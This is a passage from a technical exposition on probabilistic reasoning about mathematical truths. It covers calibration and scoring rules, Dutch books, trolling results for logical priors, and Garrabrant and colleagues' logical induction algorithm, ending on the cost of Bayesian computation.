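K is 0 when every stated probability matches the observed frequency. R is low when the reasoner has sorted the questions into groups that are nearly all true or nearly all false. K and R add up to the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and truth, which we used for the digits of pi. The log score, another common measure, is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the reasoner gave to the correct answer. Lower values are better on all four measures.

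| Answers on the million numbers | K | R | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% for every number | 0 | 0.00432 | 0.00432 | 0.0280 |
| 0 with a small factor, otherwise 1.9% | 0 | 0.00426 | 0.00426 | 0.0215 |
| 0 with a small factor, otherwise 10% | 0.00150 | 0.00426 | 0.00576 | 0.0336 |
| 0 for every number | 0.00002 | 0.00432 | 0.00434 | infinite |

The reasoner in the third row sorts the numbers as well as the one in the second, but overstates the chance of a prime so badly that the base rate scores better. Foster and Hart show how to repair this as the results come in. When the reasoner is about to state a probability, their method replaces it with the fraction of true claims among those to which the reasoner earlier assigned the same probability. The 10% would soon fall to about 1.9%. In the long run, this correction lowers the Brier score by K for any sequence of questions.

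The last row matters most for confident error. A reasoner who is certain that every number is composite is wrong about 4,340 times, yet their Brier score is barely worse than the base rate's. For a single false claim, a stated probability of 99% gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score, while 50% gets 0.25 and 0.69. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty is still just under 1, but the log penalty has doubled to 9.2, and at 100% the log penalty is infinite. The log score therefore guards better against confident falsehoods, though a single certain error makes the average infinite from then on.

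Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a reasoner who believes a claim to degree y expects the best score from stating y. For the Brier score, the expected penalty for stating x is y(1 − x)² + (1 − y)x², which equals (x − y)² + y(1 − y) and is smallest at x = y. The plain distance between x and the truth is not proper, because someone who thought a number 1.9% likely to be prime would expect the smallest penalty from stating 0 rather than 0.019.

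A system's average score depends on which questions are included. Among odd numbers alone, for example, the base rate would be 0.87%. Judging a system by its worst question instead does not help because, as MacFie points out, always answering 1/2 then scores best unless the system can solve the problem exactly.

### What a bettor can take

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes a bet on a claim A at probability p that returns c(A − p), where A is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The stake c can be positive or negative, so the bettor may take either side. MacFie cites a theorem that a Dutch book, which consists of such bets, exists exactly when some other set of probabilities would score better however things turn out, under any continuous proper scoring rule. For example, the reasoner who gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain gets a total Brier penalty of 0.52 whether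 or not it rains, while giving 0.5 to each would get 0.50.

A bettor can also exploit a reasoner who is coherent but ignorant. Suppose a reasoner prices a $1 ticket on each of the million numbers at 0.43 cents. Someone who can divide by 2, 3, 5 and 7 sells tickets on the numbers with one of these factors, which never pay out, and buys tickets on the rest, which are worth 1.9 cents on average. The bettor makes about $6,700 in total. To be safe from this bettor, the reasoner needs the informative estimate, not just a calibrated one.

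But a bettor who also divides by 11 can then profit from the 1.9%, and one with a full primality test can beat any reasoner who lacks it. The standard therefore has to specify which bettors count. Garrabrant and colleagues count polynomial-time strategies with limited risk, and rule out only unlimited profits, so a reasoner who meets their standard can still be confidently wrong on any particular question.

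### Calibration on every sequence

Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian who makes daily forecasts, learning each outcome before making the next forecast, must assign prior probability 1 to being calibrated. This holds for any subset of days, provided that each day is chosen using only what is known beforehand. Dawid considered the result destructive. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's temperature, and 80% of the temperatures turn out higher. A coherent forecaster still gives each new temperature an even chance of exceeding its stated median, and so has to dismiss the record as bad luck.

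Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated on every possible sequence, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in a single page that none can. In Oakes's proof, the probability of rain depends on the forecast. It is 1/2 higher than any forecast up to 1/2, and lower than any forecast above 1/2. Among days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain therefore settles at a value different from the forecast. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Dawid with a different proof. In a simple deterministic version of the argument, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The frequency of rain is then 100% on days with a forecast below 50% and 0% on all other days, so it always differs from the forecast by at least 50 percentage points.

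A reasoner about arithmetic faces this adversary in some of the sentences it has to judge. For any program that prints a probability for every sentence, the diagonal lemma gives infinitely many sentences that PA proves equivalent to "the program gives this sentence a probability below 1/2". PA can prove or disprove each of them by working through the program's calculation, and the program's probability is wrong by at least 50 percentage points on every one.

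*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run by randomizing. An adversary who sets the weather may know the odds with which the forecaster will choose between, say, 40% and 50%, but must fix the weather before the choice is made. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected the paper, saying the result could not be true, and it was published seven years after the first version.

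An example shows why randomizing helps. Suppose it has rained on five more of the days given a 40% chance of rain than the forecasts implied, and on five fewer of the days given a 50% chance. The forecaster now tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasting 40% and 50%.

- If it rains, a forecast of 40% adds 0.6 to the excess and a forecast of 50% takes 0.5 off the shortfall. The expected change in total error is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05.
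- If it stays dry, a forecast of 40% takes 0.4 off the excess and a forecast of 50% adds 0.5 to the shortfall. The expected change is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05.

Nature's choice makes no difference, and a finer grid of forecasts shrinks the 0.05. The forecaster can always find such a neighboring pair unless some forecast has no error, because it can only have rained too often on the 0% days and too rarely on the 100% days. Foster and Hart (2021) base all their calibration results in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* on balancing new errors against old ones in this way. They remark that this is not really forecasting, since the procedure uses only its own record. It could give calibrated forecasts about primes without using any number theory, so calibration is poor evidence of knowledge.

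Hart's proof uses game theory instead and gives a rate. A forecaster who knew nature's strategy could announce each day's true probability of rain, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2N). Random fluctuation adds at most ½√(N/T) on average over T days, which is 1/(2N) when T = N³, so the total is at most 1/N. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games then guarantees that a single randomized strategy achieves the same error bound against every strategy of nature. With this strategy, 1,000 forecasts are enough for an average error of at most 10%, and a million are enough for 1%.

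This bound is T^(2/3) in total error, and nobody improved on it until 2025. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) has since lowered the exponent to about 0.6629, which reduces the bound by about 5% over a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors. Its proof doesn't supply an efficient procedure, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives one with some exponent below 2/3.

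Randomizing has a drawback in a system meant for arithmetic, because two copies can give different answers to the same question. The coin flips must also be truly random, since a sentence can describe a pseudorandom generator's output like that of any other calculation. The alternative is to weaken calibration. The usual definition treats 49.9% and 50.1% as unrelated forecasts, but smooth calibration error pools them. This error is the largest possible value of the sum of g(p)(a − p) over all forecasts p and outcomes a, where g takes values between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than p does. On the troublesome sentences above, a program can alternate between forecasts just below and just above 1/2. Half of the sentences are then true, and the pooled forecasts are accurate.

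Deterministic forecasters can keep this weaker error small on every sequence. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, describe an existing procedure whose T forecasts are always within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of perfectly calibrated ones. Over a million forecasts, that is an average shift of at most about 0.2 percentage points. They also prove that no forecaster can keep the total distance below a constant times √T against every adversary.

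These results concern yes-or-no questions. For questions with d possible outcomes, *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012) shows that if finding equilibria in games is as hard as widely believed, no method achieves a similar weak calibration in time polynomial in d and the precision. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) notes that this proof depends on the forecaster being deterministic.

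### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

A reasoner about mathematics also has to learn from proofs, and conditionalizing on them creates a new way to become confidently wrong. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski described how someone can push the reasoner's probability for an unsettled sentence up or down at will by choosing which true theorems to show it.

The simplest version of the argument, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that a program computes P, that P obeys the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and that P gives no theorem of PA probability 0. P doesn't have to give every theorem probability 1, so the impossibility proof in the previous section doesn't apply to it.

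Let x be a sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Then some theorem t has P(t given x) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise this conditional probability would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every sentence that PA refutes. A program could use it to answer "yes" to all the theorems and "no" to all the refutable sentences. No program can do that, by the same argument that ruled out a computable completion of PA. (If P's values are available only as approximations, the argument works with 2/3 in place of 1/2.)

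The troll now proves "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is one. Conditionalizing on it removes the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of P(x), and removes none of P(not-x). The odds on x, P(x)/P(not-x), therefore fall by at least half. The updated probabilities still satisfy all the assumptions, so the troll can repeat the step. To raise the probability of x, the troll does the same to not-x.

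Suppose our number near 10¹⁰⁰ is composite, and the reasoner gives "it is prime" the base rate of 0.43%, or odds of 1 to 229. Learning fifteen well-chosen theorems multiplies those odds by at least 2¹⁵, or 32,768, which raises the probability above 99%. The log penalty rises from 0.004 to more than 4.6, even though the reasoner has learned only true statements and followed the Bayesian rule.

Discovering that a sentence has a surprising consequence is often a good reason to believe it less. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, which implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Learning this may reduce someone's confidence in the axiom. But the troll's t is true whether or not x is, so a reasoner who already knew t would learn nothing about x.

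Demski had hoped to avoid the problem by conditionalizing on "t is provable" instead of on t. He required P to respect a weak logic of provability whose consequences a program can check, but showed that the troll can still make the probabilities of some undecidable sentences swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1. The troll can also distort the probabilities of sentences that someone will later prove or refute. Demski worried more about a reasoner misleading itself through its choice of which proofs to look for than about malicious strangers.

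Another suggestion is that the reasoner should consider why it is seeing these proofs, as we would if we suspected someone was choosing which balls to show us from an urn. Demski had no good model of this. His follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, suggests that trolling is fairly easy, since a troll that lacks the computing power to halve the odds can use weaker theorems.

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists trolling. Each sentence A has a positive weight μ(A), and the weights add up to 1. Sentences are drawn at random by weight, and any that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" is rejected. The resulting sequence represents the order in which nature announces truths. When the reasoner sees a proof of A, it conditionalizes on "A was the next sentence announced", which carries more information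 than A. An undecided sentence x could always come next, so its probability never falls below μ(x) or rises above 1 − μ(not-x). The probabilities also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences nature announces, not on their order. If these include all the theorems of PA, the limit is coherent over PA.

This protection is weak for most sentences. As a reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out, fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 1%, and the bounds allow the probabilities of all the others to move between 1% and 99%. There are 9 × 10¹⁰⁰ numbers with 101 digits, so the average weight of a sentence saying that one of them is prime is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Nothing in the construction steers the probabilities of these sentences toward 0.43%, the approximate share of 101-digit numbers that are prime.

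Demski later gave up an assumption behind the whole approach in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*. He argues that a reasoner can trust its future self without already having conditional probabilities that match the future self's reaction to each proof. The reasoner only needs to adopt its future self's probability for a claim when it learns what that probability is, so a system can learn from proofs by some method other than conditionalization.

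### Certainty without proof

In the trolling argument, the reasoner's limited computing power is essential. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, proves a related result that applies even to a logically omniscient reasoner. He considers a function P(s given T) that accepts any consistent theory T, including one with infinitely many axioms, and assumes that

- if T proves that exactly one of several sentences is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1;
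- P(s and r given T) = P(r given T) × P(s given T and r);
- if s proves every sentence in T, then adding T to any other theory does not lower the probability of s.

Garrabrant shows that no such P reserves probability 1 for sentences that the theory proves. Start with no axioms and a sentence s that logic alone does not settle. Choose a sentence r that s leaves open. Either "s and r" or "s and not-r" has at most half the probability of s. In the first case add the axiom "s implies r", and in the second add "s implies not-r", which halves the odds on s as before. Repeat this with a new r each time, and let T be the theory with all the axioms added along the way. Since not-s proves every one of them, the third condition makes not-s at least as probable given T as at any finite stage. So not-s has probability 1 given T, although T does not prove it. (The only way out is for s to have had probability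 0 or 1 from the start, which breaks the requirement at once.)

The third condition follows from the other two when T is finite, because the product rule divides the probability of s by a number no greater than 1. Garrabrant suspected that the condition must be assumed separately when T is infinite, but left the question open.

In the comments on the post, János Kramár disputed that a good P must accept arbitrary infinite theories, including ones that no program can list. Benya Fallenstein replied that, with a suitable choice of the sentences r, only the difficulty of computing P stops a program from listing T. She found this restriction worrying in practice because a system should be able to reason about calculations larger than its own. Another commenter was not troubled, since T amounts to infinite evidence against s. No finite part of the argument forces certainty, so a system that has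 seen only finitely many proofs can still keep probability 1 for what it has proved.

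## Building a logical inductor

A system can learn from proofs without conditionalizing on them. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices, and require that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. They call a process that meets this requirement a logical inductor. The requirement is a weaker version of the one in the Dutch book argument.

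### Theorems, prices and traders

The proofs come from a deductive process, a program that adds theorems to a finite list day by day. A "day" is one round of the procedure and lasts as long as the computation takes. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share of sentence A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. We write Pₙ(A) for the price of A on day n. The market must buy or sell any number of shares at that price.

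A trader is a program that receives the day number n and writes out its orders in a number of steps polynomial in n. Each order is a formula that turns the prices through day n into a number of shares to buy or sell. The formula can use fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by anything that is at least 1. For example, a trader might buy Pₙ(not-not-A) − Pₙ(A) shares of A and sell the same number of shares of not-not-A. If A costs 40 cents and not-not-A costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of A for 4 cents, sells a tenth of a share of not-not-A for 5 cents, and keeps a cent at no risk.

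These operations make every order a continuous function of the prices, so a tiny change in price changes the order only slightly. Without this restriction, no market could be safe. Let X be the sentence "the price of X today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought a share below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would profit at any price. A continuous order must pass through zero between buying and selling, so there is a price at which the trader does nothing.

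### What counts as exploitation

A deductive process may take a very long time to settle what a share is worth, and it never settles shares in sentences that PA leaves undecided. The definition of exploitation therefore uses the value of a trader's holdings in every "plausible world". A world assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day n if every theorem on that day's list is true in it. The trader's net worth in a world is the cash it has received minus the cash it has spent, plus $1 for each share it has bought in a sentence that is true in that world, minus $1 for each such share it has sold.

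A trader exploits the market if the trader's net worths, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor relative to a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's lowest plausible net worth is −$4.50, reached on day 9. From day 10 onward, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit.

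A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither proves nor refutes A or B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader would exploit it.

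For any deductive process, there is a computable market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. This is Garrabrant and colleagues' main theorem, as stated in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). The proof gives an explicit algorithm for constructing the market.

### The algorithm

The algorithm needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, but no program can determine in general which other programs run in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial f, and on day n it runs the program on input n for at most f(n) steps. If the program has produced valid orders by then, the algorithm uses them. Otherwise, this trader does nothing that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on the list.

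Next, the algorithm limits each trader's losses. It makes copies of the trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each day it checks how much the copy with budget b could lose in each plausible world and, where necessary, scales down the copy's orders so that its net worth cannot fall below −b. If the original trader's net worth has already reached −b in some plausible world, the copy stops trading. Each check is finite because it involves only the sentences that the trader has bought or sold. A trader that exploits the market has a lower bound on its net worth, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly like the original.

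The algorithm then merges all the copies into a single trader, multiplying the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The first trader's $1 copy has weight 1/4, its $2 copy 1/8, and so on. The calculation is finite because only the first n traders take part on day n, and a trader's copies all behave alike once their budgets are large enough. The copies' combined weighted losses can never exceed $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If any copy made unlimited profits, the merged trader would too, because the other copies could not lose enough to cancel them.

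Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the merged trader gains almost nothing. Such prices always exist. Given any prices between 0 and 1 for the sentences that the merged trader might trade today, we can add to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtract the number it would sell, and cut off the result at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous and always gives prices between 0 and 1, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can only buy shares priced at $1 and sell shares priced at $0, so it cannot profit, whatever turns out to be true.

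Suppose there is only one sentence to trade, and the merged trader orders 0.6 − p shares of it at price p. It would buy a tenth of a share at 50 cents and sell a tenth at 70 cents, so the fixed point is 60 cents, where it orders nothing. If it instead orders one share at every price, the only fixed point is $1.

A fixed point may involve irrational prices, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the merged trader cannot gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Its total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so neither it nor any of the traders it combines can exploit the market.

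### Prices that run ahead of the proofs

Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. Let Aₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". PA can prove each Aₙ separately by working through the computation. Suppose this proof appears on day 2ⁿ, and the market always prices Aₙ at 50 cents on day n. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, and then buy another.

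| Day of purchase | Sentence | Day the proof appears | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁ | 2 | $0.50 |
| 2 | A₂ | 4 | $1.00 |
| 4 | A₄ | 16 | $1.50 |
| 16 | A₁₆ | 65,536 | $2.00 |
| 65,536 | A₆₅₅₃₆ | 2^65,536 | $2.50 |

The trader never has more than 50 cents at risk, and its profit has no upper limit, so it exploits the market. The profit grows very slowly, since the day number in the table's last row has 19,729 digits.

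The market might underprice the sentences only on days when this trader isn't buying. A more careful trader keeps track of how many shares it holds in sentences not yet proved and buys only enough to bring that number up to one. It buys the full amount at 80 cents or less, gradually less as the price rises, and nothing at 90 cents or more. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, and each share eventually makes a profit of at least 10 cents. If Pₙ(Aₙ) were below 80 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works with thresholds closer to $1, such as 98 and 99 cents, so in a logical inductor Pₙ(Aₙ) must approach $1.

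The algorithm's prices can stay at 50 cents for a while only if other traders sell as many shares as this one buys. Those sellers lose money each time a proof arrives, and their budgets are limited.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general result, which they call provability induction. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are. If PA refutes every sentence in the sequence instead, the price converges to 0. The program only has to write the sentences down, which can be easy even when finding out whether they are true is very hard. The choice of day n matters little, because the result also applies to the sequence A₂, A₄, A₆ and so on, which means the price of A₂ₙ on day n has the same limit.

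Prices also come to reflect logical relationships between sentences that the market cannot yet settle. For example, PA proves that exactly one of the ten sentences assigning a value to a remote digit of pi is true. If their prices added up to more than $1 by some fixed margin on infinitely many days, a trader could repeatedly sell one share of each, pay out $1 and keep the difference. For a sequence of such digits, the total price on day n of the ten sentences about the nth digit therefore converges to $1 as n grows, whereas the proof-search program gave such sentences a total of 5.

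The individual prices converge to 1/10 if the digits look random to the traders. Roughly, this means that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of these digits in which the long-run share of 7s differs from a tenth. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits whose positions grow so fast that nobody has a practical way to calculate the digits. If these digits look random in this sense, a logical inductor comes to value the ticket in Savage's problem as a sensible person would, without computing the digit.

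Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that a logical inductor's prices could help two programs that can read each other's code decide whether to cooperate. A program that searches for a proof of limited length either proves that the other will cooperate or gets no information. A logical inductor could assign a probability to cooperation before a proof is found, and revise it as more theorems are proved.

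### Prices in the long run

The price of every sentence converges. Suppose a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents each time. Some continuous version of this strategy would exploit the market. Convergence holds for any computable order in which the deductive process releases its theorems, even one chosen to mislead the reasoner. Demski's troll therefore cannot make a logical inductor's price swing forever, although the theorem doesn't limit how far the price moves before it settles.

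The limiting prices are coherent. A theorem's price converges to 1, because a trader could otherwise wait for the proof and then buy one share every day at a discount. If PA proves that A and B are not both true, the limiting prices of A and B add up to the limiting price of "A or B", because a trader could otherwise profit from the difference day after day. These limits are only limit computable, which is consistent with the proof that no program can compute a coherent prior.

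Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting prices obey a form of Cromwell's law, which they call non-dogmatism. Suppose PA does not refute A. A trader with $1 buys one share of A if the price falls to 50 cents, another if it falls to 25 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than $1. If the price fell toward 0, the trader would collect unlimited shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world, because A stays consistent with everything on the list. So the limiting price of A is above 0. By the same reasoning, a sentence that PA does not prove has a limiting price below 1.

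Two stronger theorems give lower bounds on limiting prices. If a program can list infinitely many axioms that are consistent with PA, the limiting prices of the first axiom, the first two together, the first three together and so on all stay above a single positive number. The limiting price of any sentence that PA does not refute is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and C is the same positive constant for all sentences. This minimum is therefore higher for simple sentences than for complicated ones.

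Non-dogmatism means that a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true general laws. PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the price of "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" converges to 1. The inductor therefore comes to assign high probability to finding no contradiction in any search it can describe, while keeping some probability on nonstandard models in which PA is inconsistent. Some such limitation is unavoidable, because a 2013 result by Sawin and Demski, which Garrabrant and colleagues cite, shows that no computable process can converge to probabilities that are non-dogmatic, assign probability 1 to every law whose cases all hold, and satisfy even a very weak form of coherence.

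A logical inductor is also calibrated in a limited sense. Consider a sequence of sentences that PA can settle, and the days n on which the market prices the nth sentence at about 80 cents. If the fraction of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 80%. Otherwise, it keeps returning to about 80%. Days near the edge of the price range count only partially, much as smooth calibration pools neighboring forecasts.

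Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the fraction of true sentences never converges. One sentence depends on whether a remote digit of pi is even, the next ten all depend on another digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give every sentence 50%. But each group is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, so after each group the fraction of true sentences is close to 0 or 1, depending on the latest digit. The estimates therefore look badly calibrated, although each was reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such errors average out on any suitably chosen series of sentences in which a polynomial-time program can determine whether the earlier sentences are true before the market prices the next one.

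### A sentence about its own price

Let Xₙ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the price of Xₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price on day n is 70 cents, Xₙ is true, and buyers make 30 cents a share. If the price is 90 cents, Xₙ is false, and sellers make 90 cents a share. Some trader would exploit a market that kept setting prices like these day after day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Xₙ on day n converges to 80 cents, and that for any other threshold strictly between $0 and $1, the price converges to that threshold.

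The actual price on day n still falls on one side of the threshold. If it is 79.9999 cents, Xₙ is true and a share is worth $1. A trader could make about 20 cents by buying a share, but its order has to be nearly the same at 79.9999 cents as at 80.0001, so it cannot buy at the first price and sell at the second. It could avoid this limit only by computing the price in advance and placing a fixed order, which it does not have time to do. The price therefore stays near 80 cents, which is about 20 cents too low when Xₙ is true and about 80 cents too high when it is false. By the calibration theorem, the fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%.

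For most sentences, the market's estimates of its own prices become accurate. If Pₙ(Aₙ), the price of Aₙ on day n, lies between a and b and not too close to either, the market's price for the statement "Pₙ(Aₙ) is between a and b" approaches $1. If Pₙ(Aₙ) is clearly outside that range, the statement's price approaches $0. The required distance from a and b shrinks to zero as n grows. This resembles the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors, but it holds for a computable process, with errors that vanish only in the limit.

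The current price of a sentence also approaches the market's current expectation of its price on some later day. And roughly, the probability of a sentence, given that its future price will be above 95 cents, approaches a value of at least 95%. This second theorem uses a blurred threshold because a sharp one fails for self-referential sentences. For example, a sentence that says its own future price will be below 50 cents is certainly false given that the price will be 50 cents or more.

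### Running time and rates of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting "but ultimately impractical". They say it uses resources inefficiently, does not decide which questions are worth thinking about, and has good properties that hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they appear.

The search for prices is one reason the algorithm needs so much computation. For each list of prices it tries, the algorithm compares the merged trader's gains under every possible combination of truth values for the traded sentences. Each extra sentence can double the number of combinations, and the algorithm may have to try an enormous number of price lists before one works. It must then start again the next day with more traders.

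A better search could shorten this computation, but a logical inductor must always have more computing time than the traders it resists. The theorems already given imply that no logical inductor over PA can compute its prices for day n in time polynomial in n. Suppose one could. A polynomial-time program could then compute the price of Xₙ on day n, check whether it is below 80 cents, and write down whichever of Xₙ and not-Xₙ is true. PA proves each sentence the program writes, since it can check the computation. By provability induction, the prices of these sentences on day n would converge to $1. But the price of Xₙ converges to 80 cents and that of not-Xₙ to 20 cents, so this is impossible.

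Garrabrant and colleagues note that inductors built with weaker traders, each limited to about n² steps on day n, would run faster but be "dumber", because they would miss patterns that take longer to find.

The theorems also give no bound on how long the prices take to become accurate. Provability induction guarantees that, for any margin of error, there is a day N after which the price of the nth theorem on day n stays within that margin of $1, but it doesn't limit how large N can be.

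The construction bounds a trader's total profit, but only very weakly. In every plausible world the merged trader is worth less than $1, and all the copies of other traders together can have lost at most $2. A trader's profit multiplied by the combined weight of its copies is therefore below $3. Suppose the trader from the table is 20th on the algorithm's list. It never risks as much as $1, so all its copies trade alike and have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰. The bound then allows it a profit of about $3.1 million, or 6.3 million purchases at 50 cents' profit each, and its fifth purchase does not pay out until day 2^65,536. Other traders can find the pattern and profit from it faster, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, so the prices may rise much sooner, though this bound does not guarantee it.

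### What can go wrong on a given day

The criterion does not restrict the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days. Their example sets every price to 0 on day 23. We could also set the price of "0 = 1" to $1 on each of the first trillion days. Traders would make a large but finite amount of money, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

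The algorithm in "Logical Induction" makes confident errors every day, even without such tampering. On any day it gives a nonzero price only to the finitely many sentences that the merged trader might order. Every other sentence has a price of 0, and so does its negation, although one of the two is true. If we instead treat these zeros as blanks that the algorithm hasn't filled in yet, then on any given day some sentences have no probability.

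The prices on a given day can be incoherent in other ways too. On day 17, for example, the market may price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent because trading has not yet made the two prices consistent. Dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B then gives a conditional probability of 1,200% for A given B. Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 100% and prove that, despite such early incoherence, the conditional prices given B form a logical inductor for PA with B added as an axiom.

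The criterion cannot require each day's prices to be fully coherent, because they would then form a computable coherent prior, which is impossible. Instead, it rules out only mistakes that a trader can profit from again and again. A polynomial-time trader can keep profiting from a systematic mistake, such as prices for the possible values of each successive digit that keep adding up to more than $1, but not from a mistake about one pair of sentences that the market corrects after 17 days.

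### One deductive process or all of them

A logical inductor is defined relative to a single deductive process, but there is a good argument for requiring one procedure to work for every deductive process. Otherwise, a designer who knows in advance which theorems will appear could build the answers into the market, which would then learn nothing.

A market can be a logical inductor even if its prices never change. Suppose the deductive process releases, on day n, every true sentence of up to 2ⁿ characters about the one-element group, and the market always prices sentences that are true of this group at $1 and false ones at $0. Once n is large, a polynomial-time trader cannot write sentences anywhere near 2ⁿ characters long. So from some day on, the process has already settled every sentence the trader can buy or sell, and the market prices them all correctly. No trader exploits this market,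 so it is a logical inductor relative to this process. If the process instead released truths about the two-element group, the market would still price "there are two different elements" at $0, and a trader could buy shares in that sentence every day and gain $1 on each.

A market with built-in correct answers can fail the criterion even for the original group. If the deductive process is slow, a trader can collect free shares in false sentences faster than the process refutes them. None of these shares will ever pay, but some plausible worlds count all the unrefuted ones as true, so the trader's net worth has no upper bound. The market would pass under a weaker definition that counted only profits that exist in every plausible world. Under either definition, it fails if the same prices must work for every deductive process.

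Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems require only that the algorithm work for a single deductive process, since each theorem describes one market and the proofs it receives. Their algorithm also meets the stronger requirement of working for any deductive process, which it takes as an input. The difference matters more when someone proposes another system, because good prices on the theorems of one chosen theory may come from answers the designer built in. A test should therefore also use theories the designer did not have in mind.

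## The cost of exact and approximate Bayesian calculation

The logical induction algorithm is impractical, but ordinary Bayesian reasoning also takes a lot of computation, even for a few hundred propositions that involve no arithmetic. For sentences of arithmetic, the obstacle is computability as well as speed. With finitely many yes-or-no propositions, a program can always find the exact answer by going through every combination of truth values, so the only obstacle is time. A Bayesian has to store a prior, check that it is coherent, and update it on evidence, and each task has its own computational requirements.

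Most of the results below concern the worst case. They show that no method is fast on every problem, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. A method can still be fast on most problems that people meet in practice.

### Storing a prior

Suppose a reasoner has opinions about 300 yes-or-no propositions, such as the symptoms and diseases in a medical system. A truth assignment makes each proposition true or false, and there are 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An unrestricted prior gives each assignment its own probability. The probability of a compound sentence such as "A and not B" is the sum of the probabilities of the assignments that make it true. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a memory that stored one probability per atom could hold only about one in 20 billion of them.

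If all the propositions were independent, 300 numbers would be enough, but then learning about a symptom would never change the probability of a disease.

### Checking coherence

A reasoner could instead store probabilities for a short list of sentences and leave the rest open. It then has to check that the listed probabilities are coherent, meaning that some prior over truth assignments gives every listed sentence its stated probability. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) study this problem, known as PSAT, in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*.

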